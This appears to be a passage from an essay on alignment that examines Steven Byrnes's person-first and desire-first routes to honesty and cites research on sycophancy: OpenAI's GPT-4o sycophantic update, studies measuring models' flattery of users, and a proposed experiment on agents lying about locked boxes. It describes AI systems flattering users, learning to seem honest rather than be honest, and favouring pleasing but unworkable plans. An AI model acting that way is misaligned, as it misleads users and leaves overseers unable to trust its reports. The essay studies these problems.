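*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a lower standard than Byrnes does. It argues that an AI's scruples needn't resemble human virtue as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to go rogue. It acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a way to pursue them that its scruples permit. This standard is hard to apply to gradual persuasion, because there may be no single moment at which the AI goes rogue.

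Researchers could at least measure the drift by placing an agent in many simulated communities, giving it something to gain in half of them if a particular norm loosens, and checking whether that norm loosens faster there. They would need the other half for comparison because an agent can shift norms without meaning to. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's beginners invented rules merely by taking each other's behaviour as evidence of what was allowed, and an AI that talks to millions of people every day would supply a great deal of such evidence.

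## Two ways to acquire a trait such as honesty

Alex is proud of his honesty because he thinks Hugh, whom he admires, values it. If Alex had thought Hugh valued cunning, he might have become proud of being cunning instead. A designer who wants an agent to be proud of telling the truth therefore needs to know what determines which traits it becomes proud of. Byrnes describes two routes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

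In the person-first route, Bob's best friends or favourite celebrities think wine is wonderful. His friends are pleased with him when he talks about wine, which triggers Approval Reward. Later, imagining their pleasure is enough to trigger it, and he comes to see himself as someone who knows about wine. In the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving the taste. When he sees somebody enthuse about wine, his excitement about the wine extends to that person, and he begins to admire them. He then wants to be someone they would think well of, so in this route too he ends up proud of what he knows.

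Byrnes regards these as two ends of a spectrum, and both involve Approval Reward. In the person-first route, Bob already admires certain people and comes to like what they like. In the desire-first route, he already has the taste and comes to admire people who share it. If all his friends switched to beer, a person-first Bob would probably switch too, while a desire-first Bob might look for new friends.

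### Being honest and seeming honest

If designers take the person-first route and make an agent want the approval of Hugh, a scrupulously honest man, they still can't choose which of his preferences it learns from. Hugh likes honesty, but he also likes good news and being right. The agent will have pleased Hugh every time he approved of it, including times when it wasn't honest.

Suppose the agent gives Hugh 100 answers. He smiles at 80 true ones, frowns at 10 true ones that contain bad news, and smiles at 10 false ones because he believes them. If a smile is worth 1 and a frown −1, the true answers earn an average of 70/90, or about 0.78, and the false ones earn an average of 1. The agent would earn more by telling Hugh things he will believe and enjoy than by telling him the truth.

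Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. How an agent comes across affects how its listener reacts a moment later, so an agent that is learning to predict people will learn to recognize the impression it makes anyway. The listener's reaction often doesn't depend on whether the statement was true. He expects the person-first route to produce an agent that has something like an ordinary desire for status and would lie, cheat and steal to get approval.

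If the agent first learned to win approval by honest means, designers could stop the relevant learning before the agent discovered dishonest ones. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because he expects the agent to learn how to seem honest first.

Alex shows that the person-first route can succeed. But he believed that Hugh cared about honesty, and an agent that learns from Hugh's smiles might conclude otherwise.

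### An update that users liked

Language models provide some evidence, because developers train them partly on people's approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

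OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It describes this as an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also noted that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

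Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier OpenAI post in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

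OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals were so different from the ones the company wanted. The episode shows that writing down a desired trait isn't enough to make a model keep to it when the reward favours something else.

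### Measuring flattery

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models from five companies and found similar behaviour in all of them, which suggests that the behaviour was not just an accident of one faulty update. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng's team looked at whether models protect a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the good image of themselves that people try to keep up in company.

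The team took 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, and had another model, GPT-4o, label both the human and the AI answers. Three human annotators checked a sample of its labels and agreed with more than 83% of them. The averages were:

| Behaviour | AI models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Offering emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Using indirect language | 87% | 20% |
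| Suggesting only ways to cope or think differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the way the user framed the problem | 90% | 60% |

These figures don't show that the human answers were better. Reassurance may be what someone needs, and Cheng and colleagues cite research that found people are more likely to take polite advice. So the team also used a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone had found no bins in a park and left their rubbish hanging from a branch. The top human reply blamed them, while GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". Across 2,000 posts where Reddit had judged the poster to be at fault, the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 65%.

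A model could also get such a result by disagreeing with Reddit about morals. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a newer version of the test that addresses this by checking whether a model sides with the user, whichever side of the conflict the user is on. A model with its own firm views on litter would blame the same person no matter who asked.

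Cheng and colleagues also examined preference datasets, which record people's choices between answers and are used by developers in training. The preferred answers tended to be more sycophantic. This supports Byrnes's worry more directly than the finished models' behaviour does, because it shows what people's approval was rewarding.

Flattery also affects the people who receive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined being the person most people had judged to be wrong, and read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who read the other reply.

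In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The differences were smaller, at 1.04 and 0.49 points, but in the same direction. Nobody heard the other party's account of these conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. A gap of this size could have a large effect in training. Suppose a model flatters half the time before training, and a flattering reply gets 0.46 more reward, roughly the difference in quality ratings in the live conversations. By the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, the model would flatter 91% of the time after training at λ = 0.2.

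Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science* under the same title, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

### How far ratings resemble Approval Reward

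Evidence about ratings is relevant to the person-first route because, in both cases, learning strengthens whatever came before a person's pleasure, and nobody specifies which feature of the behaviour pleased them.

But a click on a thumbs-up button is a behaviour-only reward, whereas Approval Reward depends on what the agent believes someone feels about it. ChatGPT's raters were also ordinary users who weren't chosen for their honesty, and an agent with Approval Reward would care much more about some people's opinions than others'. OpenAI's expert testers were more like Hugh than the average user was, and some of them sensed a problem, so better judges might help. Still, none explicitly reported sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style.

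The desire for approval also shapes people throughout their lives, and they can get pleasure from just imagining approval. A language model mostly stops learning once its developers release it, and much of its conduct comes from the text it imitated before anyone rated its answers. OpenAI reduced much of the GPT-4o problem overnight by changing the model's standing instructions, but new instructions would be unlikely to change a person who craved admiration.

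The evidence therefore supports Byrnes's claim that choosing the judges doesn't determine which of their preferences a learner picks up. We can learn much less from it about whether pride could correct the problem, since none of this training was designed to give a model an imagined judge who knows when the model is flattering someone.

### Starting from a dislike of confusion

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route for honesty. The agent would start with an inborn dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. He thinks this delight could grow into pride in being clear and honest with others, much as Bob's love of wine grew into pride in his expertise. The inborn desires are not a safety measure in themselves, because any agent with goals, including one that wants to take over the world, has reason to avoid confusion.

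He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, along with his urge to tell people about anything he has figured out. He thinks compassion may develop similarly. Everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, so people come to admire compassion and then to take pride in their own.

A love of understanding doesn't obviously lead to honesty, though. A con artist may understand his victims perfectly and enjoy working out how to fool them, and his lies don't reduce his own understanding. The explanation depends on how a love of understanding things oneself leads to honesty with others, and Byrnes admits he is still hazy about this.

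He proposes two mechanisms, which could operate together. The first works through admiration. An agent that enjoys understanding things will find people who explain them exciting. This raises both *f*, how far the agent sees someone as a friend, and *a*, the arousal that person causes, in the earlier rough formula for Approval Reward. The agent then wants those people's approval, and gets it by being clear and truthful if that is what they value. The con artist is still a problem, because he may admire a brilliant swindler for explaining how a trick works.

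The other possible mechanism is that the agent's own enthusiasm affects its sense of what the listener feels. When Bob talks about wine, his pleasure in the subject may register as his listener's pleasure in him. Byrnes first attributed this to people assuming that others share their tastes. But that assumption is often false, and a highly intelligent agent would soon correct it. He now suspects some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts that doesn't depend on a mistaken belief and so might persist in more intelligent agents. He is quite uncertain about this, and calls it an important question that researchers could answer.

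If cross-talk is what matters, the agent may need emotions of its own. That would complicate Byrnes's plan for building social drives, since he leans towards having designers find and label the emotion concepts an agent learns from watching people. He says he hasn't yet worked out whether the desire-first route requires an agent to feel something like human emotions.

The sense of having understood something can also be mistaken. A conspiracy theory relieves confusion because it offers an explanation for everything, so an agent rewarded for feeling less confused might become attached to one. Designers could instead reward successful predictions. This would work for the weather, but less well for philosophy or long-range strategy, where few predictions can be checked soon enough to correct mistakes. These are among the subjects Byrnes most wants such an agent to study.

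He also concedes that the design looks convoluted. Somebody who knew a lot about AI and nothing about people would never suggest making a machine honest by giving it a dislike of confusion, a separate set of social drives and a poorly understood interaction between the two. The pessimist in his dialogue calls this a Rube Goldberg plan, after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines, and doubts that it would survive new technologies or an AI that can modify itself. The optimist replies that it may only look complicated because nobody has found the right way to describe it. The optimist also argues that if studying people turned up one unexpected method, a more general theory might lead to better ones, perhaps including one in which programmers inspect the agent's concepts and intervene directly.

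Byrnes also wonders whether he likes the idea because it means building an AI with his own temperament. He attributes his preference mainly to familiarity, and argues that copying a human pattern at least lets designers draw on human experience when they look for ways it could fail. That is an advantage, but his account of how he became honest relies on introspection. He might have had honest parents whom he admired, in which case the person-first route worked for him and he misremembers the order.

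### When people don't want the truth

Byrnes calls the agent he has in mind a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It could read books and websites but not change them. Its job would be to figure out how humanity could protect itself from an uncontrollable superintelligence, and to discuss the options with people. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is his favourite because the others he can think of seem worse.

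Byrnes objects to an obvious alternative, an agent that takes pride in being helpful, because most people's idea of helpfulness leaves room for flattery. They don't consider it kind to keep pressing somebody who would rather agree to disagree, so an agent that modelled itself on their idea of a helpful person would let important mistakes pass. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, notes that a model that puts the user's autonomy first may also avoid correcting them, even when they are plainly wrong.

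Byrnes's optimist replies that a flatterer can still be useful if people can check its work, for example by running a program it wrote. The pessimist answers that people can't check the advice that matters most here. If a company asks an AI how to prevent a catastrophe and grades the plan by how it sounds, it will get a plan that sounds good whether or not it would work.

A reader suggested making the AI cautious and paying it for advice. An AI that strongly preferred a small, certain payment to a gamble would have little reason to rebel. Byrnes pointed out that the same preference could make it flatter people. Suppose the AI receives $500 whenever people accept its plan. If they are sure to accept a pleasant plan that won't work, but there is a 60% chance that they will accept an honest one, the pleasant plan is the safer choice for the AI. The reader suggested paying only once the results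 were in, but Byrnes replied that if a plan to prevent human extinction failed, nobody would be left to withhold the money.

A candid agent might still be wrong, since people with Byrnes's temperament disagree with each other all the time. He hopes that an AI could love truth more than they do and be better at finding it. People might also ignore a candid agent, especially if it recommended something drastic. It could first earn credibility by making good forecasts or solving mathematical problems, but Byrnes sees no complete solution.

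Or the agent might be able to convince people of almost anything, in which case they would no longer provide a check on its mistakes. Byrnes accepts this, and says that a serious error in an agent designed to be helpful would be just as disastrous. That may be true if the agent has bad motives, but a sincerely mistaken agent seems more dangerous if it keeps arguing than if it drops the subject when someone objects.

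Another reader asked how the agent would decide which truths to pursue, since there are endless things to be right about. The reader suspected that people choose among them by unconsciously calculating status. Byrnes answered that, besides its enjoyment of understanding and its principles, the agent should have some long-term goals, such as wanting the future to go well. The balance is delicate, because the agent would have to care enough about the future to pursue the important questions, but not so much that it might escape and act on its own.

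An agent that seeks approval from real people risks becoming sycophantic, but Byrnes's reasons for keeping some of that motivation, such as respect for democratic fairness, still matter here. An agent that wanted only to be right might see no reason to stop talking when its listeners had heard enough.

Tact may make it easier for an agent to be candid and still win approval. If the agent gently tells a man that he was wrong to leave his rubbish in a tree, the man may be more likely to listen. But it is difficult to reward the gentle wording without also rewarding the agent for leaving out the criticism.

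### Comparing the routes in small agents

An experiment could compare the two routes without waiting for brain-like AGI. The design that follows is the writer's own proposal, not Byrnes's.

Each agent looks into boxes and tells a partner whether they contain anything valuable. It earns a commission of 0.5 for every box it calls valuable. The partner's approval is worth 1 if the report seems true and −1 if he can see that it is false. Some boxes have glass lids, so he sees the contents after the report. The others stay locked permanently. When a box is worthless, telling the truth earns the agent 1, while lying earns −0.5 if the box has a glass lid and 1.5 if it is locked.

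The approval comes from a small network that reads the agent's internal state and predicts the partner's reaction, so in principle it could respond to the agent's own knowledge that it is lying. All agents practise on glass lids first. Locked boxes then appear, and the network goes on learning from the partner's reactions. There are four groups:

| Group | Rewards besides the commission | Whose approval counts |
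|---|---|---|
| Person-first | Approval | One partner chosen by the designers |
| Added curiosity | Approval, plus a reward for learning to predict what boxes contain | The same partner |
| Learned admiration | As for added curiosity | Any partner, in proportion to how much he has helped the agent predict |
| Cross-talk | As for learned admiration, but part of the agent's pleasure in understanding counts as the partner's approval | As for learned admiration |

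The main measure is how often the agents lie about locked boxes, and whether they lie more with practice. Byrnes's view suggests the person-first agents will soon start lying and at least one of the last two groups will lie less. If the agents with added curiosity are as honest as those two groups, admiration and cross-talk contribute nothing. If all four groups lie equally often, a love of understanding doesn't turn into honesty in agents this simple, though it still might in agents with a richer idea of themselves.

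The partners' values should also vary across worlds. In half the worlds, the partners who explain things best should also care most about accurate reports. In the other half, partners' skill at explaining should be unrelated to how much they care about accuracy. If learned admiration produces honesty only in the first half, the desire-first route depends on good explainers also being honest, and designers would again have to control whom the agent meets.

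A final test would introduce a partner with a neat but false theory of which boxes are valuable. The theory fits every box the agents have seen so far but fails on later ones. If the agents come to admire the partner and keep repeating his theory after it has failed, their delight in understanding has made them value an explanation over the truth.
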